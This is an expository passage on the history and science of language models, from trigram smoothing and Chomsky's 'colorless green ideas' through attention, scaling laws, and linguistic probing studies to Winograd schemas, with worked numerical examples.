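P(w₁ … wₖ) ≈ P(w₁, w₂) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × P(w₄ | w₂, w₃) × … × P(wₖ | wₖ₋₂, wₖ₋₁)

The obvious way to estimate each factor is to count. If C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus, the relative frequency is

f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = C(w₁, w₂, w₃) / C(w₁, w₂)

The ten-word corpus *the dog chased the cat and the cat chased Anna* contains the pair *the cat* twice, followed once by *and* and once by *chased*, so f(*chased* | *the cat*) = 1/2.

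A new sentence, *the cat chased the dog*, gets a probability of zero because the sequence *cat chased the* never occurs in the corpus. A recognizer using these probabilities could never transcribe it. A bigger corpus would only partly solve this, because 5,000 words can form 125 billion trigrams, and most of them would be missing from any text IBM could have collected.

The group's first solution was to mix the trigram frequency with the frequencies of pairs and single words:

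P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

This is smoothing by linear interpolation. The three λs are zero or more and add up to 1. In practice a program picks the values that work best on text left out of the counts. With 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the last three words of the new sentence get these probabilities:

| Prediction | Trigram | Pair | Single word | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
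| *chased* after *the cat* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/10 | 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.47 |
| *the* after *cat chased* | 0 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 0 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 |
| *dog* after *chased the* | 0 | 1/3 | 1/10 | 0 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |

The product is 0.47 × 0.18 × 0.11, or about 0.0093. The model now finds the sentence unusual instead of impossible.

To compare models, the group invented perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain. For *n* predictions with a combined probability of P, it is (1/P)^(1/*n*). Here that is (1/0.0093)^(1/3), or about 4.8. The corpus has six different words, so a program that gave each one the same probability would have a perplexity of 6. The model has therefore learned something from ten words of text, though not much. Researchers now usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is about 1.56 here.

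In 1987 the group applied the noisy-channel formula to translation. It treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel, and looked for the most probable English original. The examples came from the Canadian parliament, which publishes its debates in both languages. An anonymous reviewer rejected the first results in 1988, writing that "The crude force of computers is not science."

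### Colorless green ideas

The best-known argument against statistical models was by then more than thirty years old. In 1957 Chomsky compared *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* with the same words in reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. He assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would exclude both "on identical grounds" and so could not be a model of grammar.

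Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist then at AT&T, answered Chomsky in *Formal grammar and information theory* (2000). He pointed out that Chomsky's argument depends on an unstated assumption that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Models based on raw frequencies do this, but a smoothing method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good that avoids it had been in print since 1953.

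However, IBM-style smoothing does not fully answer Chomsky. If no pair of neighbouring words in either sentence has occurred before, the formula above falls back on the frequencies of single words. The two sentences contain the same five words, so they are equally probable under the formula, just as Chomsky said. A model needs to learn from *green fields* and *new ideas* that *green ideas* is a more likely sequence than *ideas green*.

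Pereira's model does this with hidden classes. It works as follows:

1. **Put a class between neighbouring words.** Each word *x* leads to one of 16 classes *c*, and the class leads to the next word *y*. Adding up all the routes from *x* to *y* gives p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*) p(*y* | *c*).
2. **Start with arbitrary probabilities.** Nobody tells the program what the classes stand for, and the training text, from newspapers, has no grammatical labels.
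3. **Share out each pair.** For every two neighbouring words in the text, the program calculates how probable it is that each class linked them. It might assign 0.7 of a pair to one class and 0.3 to another.
4. **Recalculate.** The program adds up these fractions as if they were counts and derives new probabilities from them.
5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4.** No round can make the training text less probable, and the values eventually settle. Statisticians call this method expectation–maximization.
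6. **Score the sentences.** The program multiplies the probability of the first word by p(*y* | *x*) for each of the four pairs that follow.

A table of all word pairs from a 10,000-word vocabulary would have 100 million entries. The class model has 2 × 16 × 10,000, or 320,000, which is too few to store every pair separately, so words that occur in similar places end up with similar probabilities.

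Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that class 1 mostly leads to nouns and class 2 mostly to verbs and prepositions. *Green* leads to class 1 with probability 0.9 and to class 2 with probability 0.1. Class 1 produces *ideas* with probability 0.002, and class 2 with 0.0002. Then

p(*ideas* | *green*) = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0002 = 0.00182

In the other direction, *ideas* leads to class 1 with probability only 0.05 and to class 2 with 0.95, and the classes produce *green* with probabilities 0.001 and 0.00004. Then

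p(*green* | *ideas*) = 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.00004 = 0.000088

The grammatical order is about 21 times more probable, even if the two words never appeared next to each other in the training text. Four such pairs give a factor of 21⁴, or nearly 200,000. Pereira found about the same ratio for the complete sentences, with the grammatical one 2 × 10⁵ times more probable.

Peter Norvig of Google later repeated the comparison with books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky wrote his famous sentence. These books could not have contained it, as the newspapers might have. The ratio was still about 10,000, according to Khan, Saravanan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*.

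Pereira claimed only to have met "Chomsky's particular challenge", which is fair. The model compares two orders of the same words, so rare words affect both probabilities equally. It cannot separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general, because a short ungrammatical string such as *of the the* may well be more probable than a long grammatical sentence. It is also a finite-state device, so Chomsky's proof about nested pairs still applies to it. In 2017 Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin proposed a more sophisticated use of probabilities as the basis for a theory of grammar, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues responded with *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*.

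People do not seem to rely on raw pair counts either. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) taught volunteers an artificial language and found that they recognized grammatical sequences made of word pairs that had never occurred in the lessons.

### The company a word keeps

Pereira saw this work as a return to Zellig Harris, who had been Chomsky's teacher. Harris argued that each word has a roughly stable likelihood of occurring with particular other words, and that these likelihoods are part of the structure of a language. The distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, comes from this tradition. The British linguist J. R. Firth expressed it as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps," a phrase Saba borrowed for the title of his 2024 paper.

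The simplest way to use the idea is to count how often words occur near each other. Suppose that, in some corpus, *cat* occurs near *fur* 8 times, near *feed* 6 times and near *vote* never. The same counts for *dog* are 7, 9 and 0, and for *budget* 0, 0 and 9. Each word's counts form a list of numbers, or vector. A program can compare two vectors by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives their *dot product*. For *cat* and *dog* it is 8 × 7 + 6 × 9 + 0 × 0 = 110, and for *cat* and *budget* it is 0. The program can therefore find that *cat* is more like *dog* than like *budget* without an ontology that lists cats and dogs as animals.

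Context also helps with words that have several meanings. In Pereira's example, a passage that contains *stocks*, *bonds* and *bank* is probably about finance, so *bank* is unlikely to mean the side of a river, or *stocks* an old instrument of punishment.

Pereira's hidden-class model describes every word by a vector, since p(*c* | *x*) is a list of 16 numbers. Neural language models, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal made practical in the early 2000s, use longer vectors whose numbers don't have to be probabilities. A trigram model trained on *the cat chased* learns nothing from it about *the kitten chased*, but a neural network will make similar predictions after both if the vectors for *cat* and *kitten* are similar.

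Some relations between words also correspond to directions in the vector space. Researchers at Google reported in 2013 that if you take the vector for *king*, subtract *man* and add *woman*, the nearest word other than those three is often *queen*, even though nobody had entered any facts about gender or royalty.

### Training by gradient descent

A modern model learns its vectors rather than computing them from counts of neighbouring words. The vectors start out random, like the rest of the network's weights, and training adjusts all of them together to make better predictions.

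Suppose a network reads *the dog chased the* and has only three possible next words. It gives *cat* a score of 2, *postman* a score of 1 and *of* a score of 0. A function called *softmax* turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The probabilities are 0.665 for *cat*, 0.245 for *postman* and 0.090 for *of*.

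The text continues with *postman*. The loss for this prediction is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. It would have been zero if the network had given *postman* a probability of 1. The way to reduce the loss depends on how quickly it changes as each score changes. With softmax, that rate is the probability the network gave the word, minus 1 if the word is correct. The rates are 0.665 for *cat*, −0.755 for *postman* and 0.090 for *of*. Subtracting them from the scores lowers *cat* to 1.335, raises *postman* to 1.755 and lowers *of* to −0.090. The probability of *postman* rises to 0.55 and the loss falls to 0.60.

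A real network can change its scores only by changing the weights that produce them. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much each weight affects the loss by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. Training then moves every weight a tiny step in the direction that lowers the loss, a method called gradient descent. The steps are much smaller than in the example, because a model that learned to predict a postman after every chase would be no better than before. Over trillions of predictions, only adjustments that help with many different sentences accumulate.

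The text supplies both the context and the word to predict, so nobody has to annotate it. FrameNet's annotators needed decades to mark 200,000 examples, whereas one ordinary novel gives a language model about 100,000 predictions to learn from.

Models predict tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, so a model with a fixed vocabulary can still spell out a new name. This makes perplexities hard to compare between models that split text differently. If one model gives a word a probability of 1/16 in a single step, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the word's probability is still 1/16, but the perplexity per token is 4.

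### Attention

The neural models of the early 2010s mostly processed text one token at a time, updating a running summary as they went. In principle they could carry information over any distance, but in practice the influence of earlier words faded. In 2017 a group at Google introduced the transformer, a network that uses a mechanism called *attention* to let each position draw directly on every earlier position.

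Consider how a sentence that begins *The dogs near the gate* should continue. A trigram model sees only *the gate* and will prefer *was* to *were*. A transformer has access to *dogs*. For each token it computes three vectors:

- a query, which represents the kind of information that would help at this position;
- a key, which represents the kind of information that this token can supply;
- a value, which is the information itself.

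The network takes the dot product of the current query with every key, divides by the square root of *d*, the length of these vectors, and applies softmax. The result is a set of attention weights that add up to 1, which it uses to average the values:

output = Σ softmax(q · k / √*d*) v

Here is the calculation with made-up vectors of length 4, leaving out both instances of *the*. The last word, *gate*, has the query (2, 1, 0, 0). For simplicity, each value is a single number that is 1 for plural, −1 for singular and 0 for neither.

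| Word | Key | q · k | Divided by √4 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dogs* | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| *near* | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| *gate* | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | −1 |

The output is 0.665 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.245 × (−1) = 0.42, which is positive, so later parts of the network can favour *were*. The sum would have been much the same if *dogs* had been ten words further back. Because the dot products do not depend on order, transformers need separate information about each token's position.

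In a real model, gradient descent sets the weights that turn each token's vector into its query, key and value, so nobody assigns a number to plurals or designs a query to match a subject. A model typically has dozens of layers, each with many attention calculations side by side, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. After a few layers, the vector at *gate* represents both the word and much of its context.

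Transformers also make better use of the processors they are trained on. A network that updates a running summary has to finish one token before it starts the next, whereas a transformer can train on thousands of positions at once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the transformer's lead over older networks grows as models get bigger. This may be why it had such large consequences, since it arrived just as companies were becoming willing to pay for very large models.

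### Scaling laws in 2020 and 2022

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how the loss of a transformer depends on its size. When the network had enough text and training time, they found

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where L is the loss and N the number of weights. Ten times as many weights multiply the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84. They found a similar formula for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, so that ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 0.80. The gains are modest but regular, and the formulas held over many orders of magnitude. A company could therefore train a few small models and predict the loss of one a hundred times larger before paying for it.

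The 2020 study also gave advice on how to spend a larger budget. With ten times as much computation, a developer should make the network about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. For two years the largest models roughly followed this advice, and it was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that weights and text should grow at the same rate. They put the blame partly on how the earlier experiments had set the size of the training steps. Their formula is

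L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the cost of having a finite network and the third is the cost of having read a finite amount of text. The 1.69 is what would remain with an unlimited amount of both, because even a perfect model cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose.

To test the formula, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as its older model Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights.

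| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Computation, about 6 × N × D operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Cost of finite size | 0.052 | 0.084 |
| Cost of finite text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher was larger than it needed to be and was trained on too little text. Chinchilla also did better on practical tests, scoring about 68 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI later re-fitted DeepMind's data and got somewhat different constants, so the constants are unlikely to be accurate to three decimal places, but the researchers confirmed the general rule of about 20 tokens per weight.

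### What the formulas leave out

The scaling laws describe what happens when a developer trains the same kind of model on the same kind of text with more computing power. In practice, the methods and the text have improved too. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still values loss as a way to forecast how strong a model will be once it has learned to predict text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). On the day that article appeared, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that much of the recent gain in capabilities had come from better algorithms, not just more computing power, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train,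 and outsiders had generally guessed too high. McCandlish added that computing power is still an important basis for AI research and development.

Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the research institute MIRI, cites a standard estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of three each year from 2012 to 2023. That estimate mainly covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A later study, Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), put the yearly factor at about six. MIRI's own estimate is 16 to 60, but it counts the model trained with the least computation to match a level others had already reached, and it includes training after pretraining.

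Better text seems to account for much of the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newest text gave the same results as the oldest with a twelfth of the computation, and the newest recipe reduced computation by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44, or 1.9 per year. That is lower than the other estimates, but these models were tiny, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, and that better recipes probably helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

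The loss has recently begun to fall much faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on computer code from its own projects that it had held back from training. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 14 per cent a year in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions two reasons for caution: OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, and the amount of held-back text was small.

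Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that predicting text is still the core of the technology. A good predictor can also compress text, because a program can give the most probable continuations the shortest codes. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques "harness" the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a common scale of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models also hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Today's models therefore owe their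 abilities to learning from the results of their own attempts as well as from text.

### Whether the models simply memorise

The largest neural models of 2020 and 2021 had about one weight for every token they were trained on, but that ratio has changed greatly since then. People who suspect that a network's many weights let it store its training text instead of learning from it usually assume that it needs about one weight per token. A trigram model does work roughly like that, since each new word of text can add one entry to its table of counts.

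| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 9 billion | 6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8.2 billion | 36 trillion | 4,400 |

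The last two are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 220 times as much text per weight as Chinchilla. Developers exceed DeepMind's rule by so much because it minimises only the cost of training, while a smaller model is also cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that the leading commercial models exceed the rule by up to 100 times.

Qwen3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Its training text takes up about 144 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token, nearly 9,000 times as much. Ordinary compression programs shrink English text to perhaps a quarter of its size, and no method comes close to a nine-thousandth, so the model cannot have stored more than a small fraction of its training text.

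The arithmetic is less decisive for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Its weights would take up about 2 terabytes at the same precision, against 62 terabytes of text, so it has room to store a good deal of it. Language models reproduce some passages word for word, especially those that appear often in the training text, and Khan and colleagues note that larger models do so more often.

Pereira had warned against judging a model by the number of its weights. In statistical learning theory, generalisation depends on how many distinctions a class of models can make among examples, which need not match the number of adjustable values. A more direct test is to measure perplexity on text that was not used in training. The raw trigram table from the ten-word corpus reproduces that corpus well but gives *the cat chased the dog* a probability of zero. A network that had only memorised its training text would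 fail in the same way on new text, but OpenAI reported falling losses on code that its models had not trained on.

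## What language models learn about grammar and meaning without being told

A falling loss on new text shows that a model has learned something general, but the gain could come from grammar, facts about the world or journalists' stock phrases. Saba acknowledged in 2023 that language models had shown "a mastery of syntax" and "quite a bit of semantics", although nobody had given them rules for either. Linguists have since tested the claim about syntax in detail. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) groups their methods by whether they examine a model's behaviour, read information out of its internal states, or change those states to see what happens.

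### Comparing the probabilities of two sentences

A model's probabilities depend on what people tend to talk about as well as on grammar, so they don't directly show which sentences the model treats as grammatical. Suppose one sentence in a million is *the dogs bark* and one in ten billion is *the walruses sneeze*. If writers mistakenly write *the dogs barks* once for every thousand times they get it right, the mistake has a probability of one in a billion, which makes it ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence about walruses.

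The solution is to compare two sentences that differ only in grammar, such as *the dogs bark* and *the dogs barks*, much as Pereira compared two orders of the same words. Linguists call these a minimal pair. Both sentences express the same thought, so its rarity cancels out. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* Within pairs, the models' preferences correlated with those of human judges. Across unrelated sentences, probability was poor at separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as the reasoning predicts.

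*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) applies the method to 101 languages, with more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in which one sentence has a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. *BLiMPPI* (2026) applies it to polarity items, words like *ever* that normally need a negative or a question nearby. For example, *nobody has ever left* is fine, but *somebody has ever left* is not. Guessing would score 50 per cent on either test. The table gives each model's accuracy on agreement, then on polarity items.

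| Language | Goldfish | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | OLMo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 98.4 / 91.5 | 96.0 / 93.6 | 91.0 / 85.1 | 79.7 / 55.3 |
| Armenian | 98.4 / 95.2 | 97.9 / 97.6 | 98.4 / 92.9 | 86.9 / 45.2 |
| Greek | 98.8 / 93.1 | 99.5 / 96.6 | 99.3 / 92.0 | 96.9 / 69.0 |
| Slovak | 95.2 / 96.3 | 95.7 / 95.6 | 91.8 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 50.3 |
| Urdu | 96.4 / 95.0 | 97.5 / 96.7 | 97.5 / 98.3 | 96.5 / 83.3 |

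The Goldfish models have only 125 million weights each, and each learned from about a gigabyte of text in a single language. They still beat Llama 70B, which has 560 times as many weights, on both tests in Icelandic and Slovak. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that the Goldfish models averaged 95.8 per cent on agreement across European languages. For this kind of grammar, enough text in the right language evidently matters more than a large network. The polarity scores are less certain, because some languages have very few pairs (Armenian has 42).

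Subject-verb agreement is also a fairly easy test. Many verbs are next to their subjects, so a model could score well just by learning which words often appear together. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it represents the structure of a sentence.

### Reading a tree out of the network

A probe is a small program that researchers train to recover information from a network's vectors. Some probes look for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In *the dog barks*, *the* depends on *dog* and *dog* depends on *barks*, so *the* and *barks* are two links apart.

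Vectors can represent such a tree through distances. Put *dog* at the point (0, 0), *the* at (1, 0) and *barks* at (0, 1). The squared distance is 1 between *dog* and each of the others, and 1² + 1² = 2 between *the* and *barks*, the same as the number of links. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern as follows:

1. Run a sentence through the model and take the vector **h** for each word from a middle layer.
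2. Multiply every vector by a matrix B, which is the same for all sentences.
3. Calculate the squared distance ‖B(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖² for each pair of words.
4. Adjust B until these distances match the trees that people drew for 11,827 training sentences.
5. For a new sentence, connect all the words by the links with the smallest total distance, and compare the result with the correct tree.

The model's weights stay fixed, so the probe can only find what is already there. It recovered links far more accurately than the same procedure without B, or than a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence. Its accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were. This matters because a model that had learned only familiar phrases would have no tree for an unfamiliar one such as *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*.

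However, the probe made elementary mistakes. On simple sentences, its accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were three words apart. In *The keys to the cabinet are big*, it tended to link *are* to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. It did no better than the raw vectors on the most deeply nested links. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that these mistakes may come from the probe rather than the language model. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which biases the probe, and a single matrix may be too simple to recover everything the network represents.

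Even a perfect probe would not show that a network uses information about a sentence's parse tree to choose the next word, because the network might contain that information without using it.

### Changing the network's states

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) addressed this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* by altering a model's vectors as it processed sentences in which a phrase stands far from the verb it belongs to. In *I know who the man liked*, *who* is the object of *liked*, so the sentence can end there. *I know that the man liked* needs another word, such as *him*. Linguists have long suspected that the same mechanism is at work in *It was the boy that the man liked*, which also needs no object after the verb, unlike *It was clear that the man liked*.

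Let **s** be the model's vector at some position in the sentence with *who*, and **b** the vector at the same position in the sentence with *that*. The researchers searched for a direction **a** and replaced **b** with

**b** + (**s** · **a** − **b** · **a**) **a**

This replaces the part of **b** that lies along **a** with the matching part of **s** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. For example, if **a** is (1, 0), **b** is (0.2, 0.5) and **s** is (0.9, 0.1), **b** becomes (0.9, 0.5). If **a** is the direction that records a missing object, the model should now predict that *I know that the man liked* will end after the verb.

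Boguraev and colleagues tested whether the direction **a**, found with some constructions, also worked on others. They used seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses, in three Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. A direction found without any examples of a construction usually still worked on it. It had much less effect on two controls, subject–verb agreement and the choice between verbs that do and don't take an object. The second control used the same continuations as the real tests, so the direction does not simply make full stops more likely.

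The sharing was incomplete. The direction transferred less well between sentences about people and sentences about things, a distinction the usual theories don't include, and it transferred poorly from sentences with one clause to sentences with two. The mechanism tended to transfer from common constructions to rarer ones. Futrell and Mahowald caution that a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't in the network. The controls and the restriction of the change to one direction make that less likely here.

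### "A beautiful five days"

If rare constructions share patterns with common ones, a model might learn something about a construction that is absent from its training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested this with phrases like *a beautiful five days*. The phrase is odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun and the number normally comes before the adjective.

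They trained small transformers on 100 million words, an amount of language that a person could plausibly encounter while growing up. The text contained 2,448 examples of the construction that they could find, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They then removed all of these, filled the space with other text and trained new models. In the test, a model had to prefer phrases like *a beautiful five days* to four damaged versions:

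- *a five beautiful days*
- *beautiful five days*
- *a five days*
- *a beautiful days*

It got credit only if it scored the correct phrase higher than all four, which a model choosing at random would do once in 16 tries. The score for each phrase corrects for its length and for how common its words are.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the full text | 70% |
| Trained without the construction | 47% |
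| Random choice | 6.25% |
| Model of two-word or four-word sequences | 0% |

In another version, Misra and Mahowald replaced every example with an impossible order, as in *five beautiful a days*. The models trained on this text scored 37 per cent on the impossible order, which they had seen, and 43 per cent on the real English order, which they had not seen. Apparently, the rest of English made the real order easier to learn and the impossible one harder.

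Further removals showed that the models learn the construction partly from related phrases. Performance dropped when phrases like *a few days* and sentences like *Five miles is a long way to go*, which both treat a plural measure as a single thing, were also removed from the training text. Removing a large amount of random text instead did less harm. Removing phrases like *the beautiful five days* had surprisingly little effect, although they look most similar to the construction. Even models trained without any examples of the construction gave low scores to *a blue five pencils*, which people also dislike.

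Misra and Mahowald's search could have missed some examples. To check whether this mattered, they left 300 examples of an impossible word order in the training text, more than they were likely to have missed, and found almost no effect. The 47 per cent therefore seems to reflect real generalisation, but it is far from mastery, since people had rated every phrase in the test as clearly acceptable.

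Meaning is harder than grammar to learn from so little text. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained similar models on the same 100 million words, in which *let alone* occurs fewer than 300 times. The models scored between 88 and 99 per cent on tests of its grammar. For example, they correctly rejected *Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box*, which lacks the necessary negative. But they scored only 4.9 per cent on tests of its meaning, such as which pair costs more in *I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses*, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

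The scoring may explain why the result was below chance. A model had to be right both for the original sentence and for a version with the colours swapped, so one with a slight preference for black would get one right and the other wrong every time. GPT-4.1, which learned from vastly more text, scored 94 per cent when Scivetti and colleagues put the problem to it as a question. Models can therefore learn the meaning from text, but small ones learn the form first. This does not fit well with construction grammar, the theory behind Goldberg's work, which holds that people learn a construction's form and meaning together.

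### The String Statistics Strawman

Many linguists think that no experiment of this kind could show that a language model knows grammar. Futrell and Mahowald call their reasoning the String Statistics Strawman and set it out in four steps:

1. A language is a formal system that generates sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models, like the old models that predicted each word from the last few, are statistical and learn from strings of words.
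3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings cannot capture such a system.
4. Language models therefore do not model language in that sense.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that step 4 does not follow from steps 2 and 3. Step 2 concerns what a model learns from, while step 3 concerns what it contains after training. These are much the same for a trigram model, which contains little besides counts of three-word sequences in its training text. But a system that learns from strings can also build other kinds of representation from them, just as children learn language from sound and can represent more than sounds.

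Probabilities are also compatible with grammatical structure. The parser that determined whether Anna had the telescope did so by multiplying the probabilities of parts of parse trees.

This reply shows only that language models could represent grammatical structure. Whether they do is a question for experiments like those above, and the answer so far is that they do so imperfectly. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the models' analyses can be wrong and don't always generalise as people's do. (Mahowald is also a co-author of three of the studies described here, on sentence pairs, missing objects and *a beautiful five days*.)

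### The evidence on the other side

*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) calls the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse flattened strings, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures. Much of this argument repeats steps 2 to 4, and the experiments with altered vectors are evidence against it.

Bolhuis and colleagues make a stronger argument about learning. Children can build structures for which they have heard no relevant examples, and at some stages they say things that no adult around them says. Models need enormous amounts of text and do not go through these stages. To illustrate the difference, Bolhuis and colleagues compare a data centre that needs 70 megawatts with a brain that needs about 20 watts. They add that models also learn languages that no child could, which is more relevant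 to the question of what a learner assumes in advance.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that many of the models linguists study are tiny, and estimate that training one at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity. The experiment with *a beautiful five days* also shows that a network can learn something about a structure without any examples of it. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models develop differently from children and consider the difference worth investigating.

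Elliot Murphy and colleagues (2025) questioned chatbots about grammar directly and concluded that ChatGPT does not represent the fundamental principles of linguistic structure. One of their prompts asked for a tree, in the style of Chomsky's minimalist programme, for *The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John*. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan replied to this prompt by pointing out that children speak well before they can analyse a sentence. The test sentence, as Lupyan quotes it, also has three subjects but only two verbs, so it is impossible to draw a complete tree for it.

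Murphy and colleagues also asked models to pretend that *glart* is both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, and to judge whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were not sure of the answer. When they tried the prompt on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 answered as intended and added that the answer depends on whether the one who pleases is the subject of the verb.

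Questions like these can also make a model seem less capable than it is. According to Lupyan, models trained only to predict text seem unable to answer explicit questions about grammar, even though the probabilities they assign distinguish good sentences from bad ones. They gain this ability after a little further training on instructions and answers, even if none of the examples concern grammar. A model may therefore follow a rule even when it answers questions about that rule incorrectly.

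### Winograd schemas

Tests of common sense have had a similar history. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed one based on an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In a typical item, the task is to say what *it* refers to in *The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big*. If *big* changes to *small*, the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, and *trophy* and *suitcase* have no obvious association with either word. The designers thought that getting both right required knowing how objects fit into containers. Lenat thought a program needed the same kind of knowledge to understand *the box is in the pen*.

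The best program at a 2016 competition solved 58 per cent of a related set of problems. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google used language models to compare the probabilities of *because the trophy is too big* and *because the suitcase is too big*, and solved about 64 per cent of the standard collection of 273 problems. In 2019 a group led by Keisuke Sakaguchi collected some 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and trained a language model on them. The model then solved 90 per cent of the original 273.

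By then researchers had started to find shortcuts in the problems. The designers had warned about examples like *The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast*, where a program can choose the racecar just because *racecar* and *fast* often occur together. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that about one in seven of the standard problems allowed this kind of association. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model solved both versions of a problem, and scores fell sharply. The problems had also been on the web for years, so models could have been trained on the answers.

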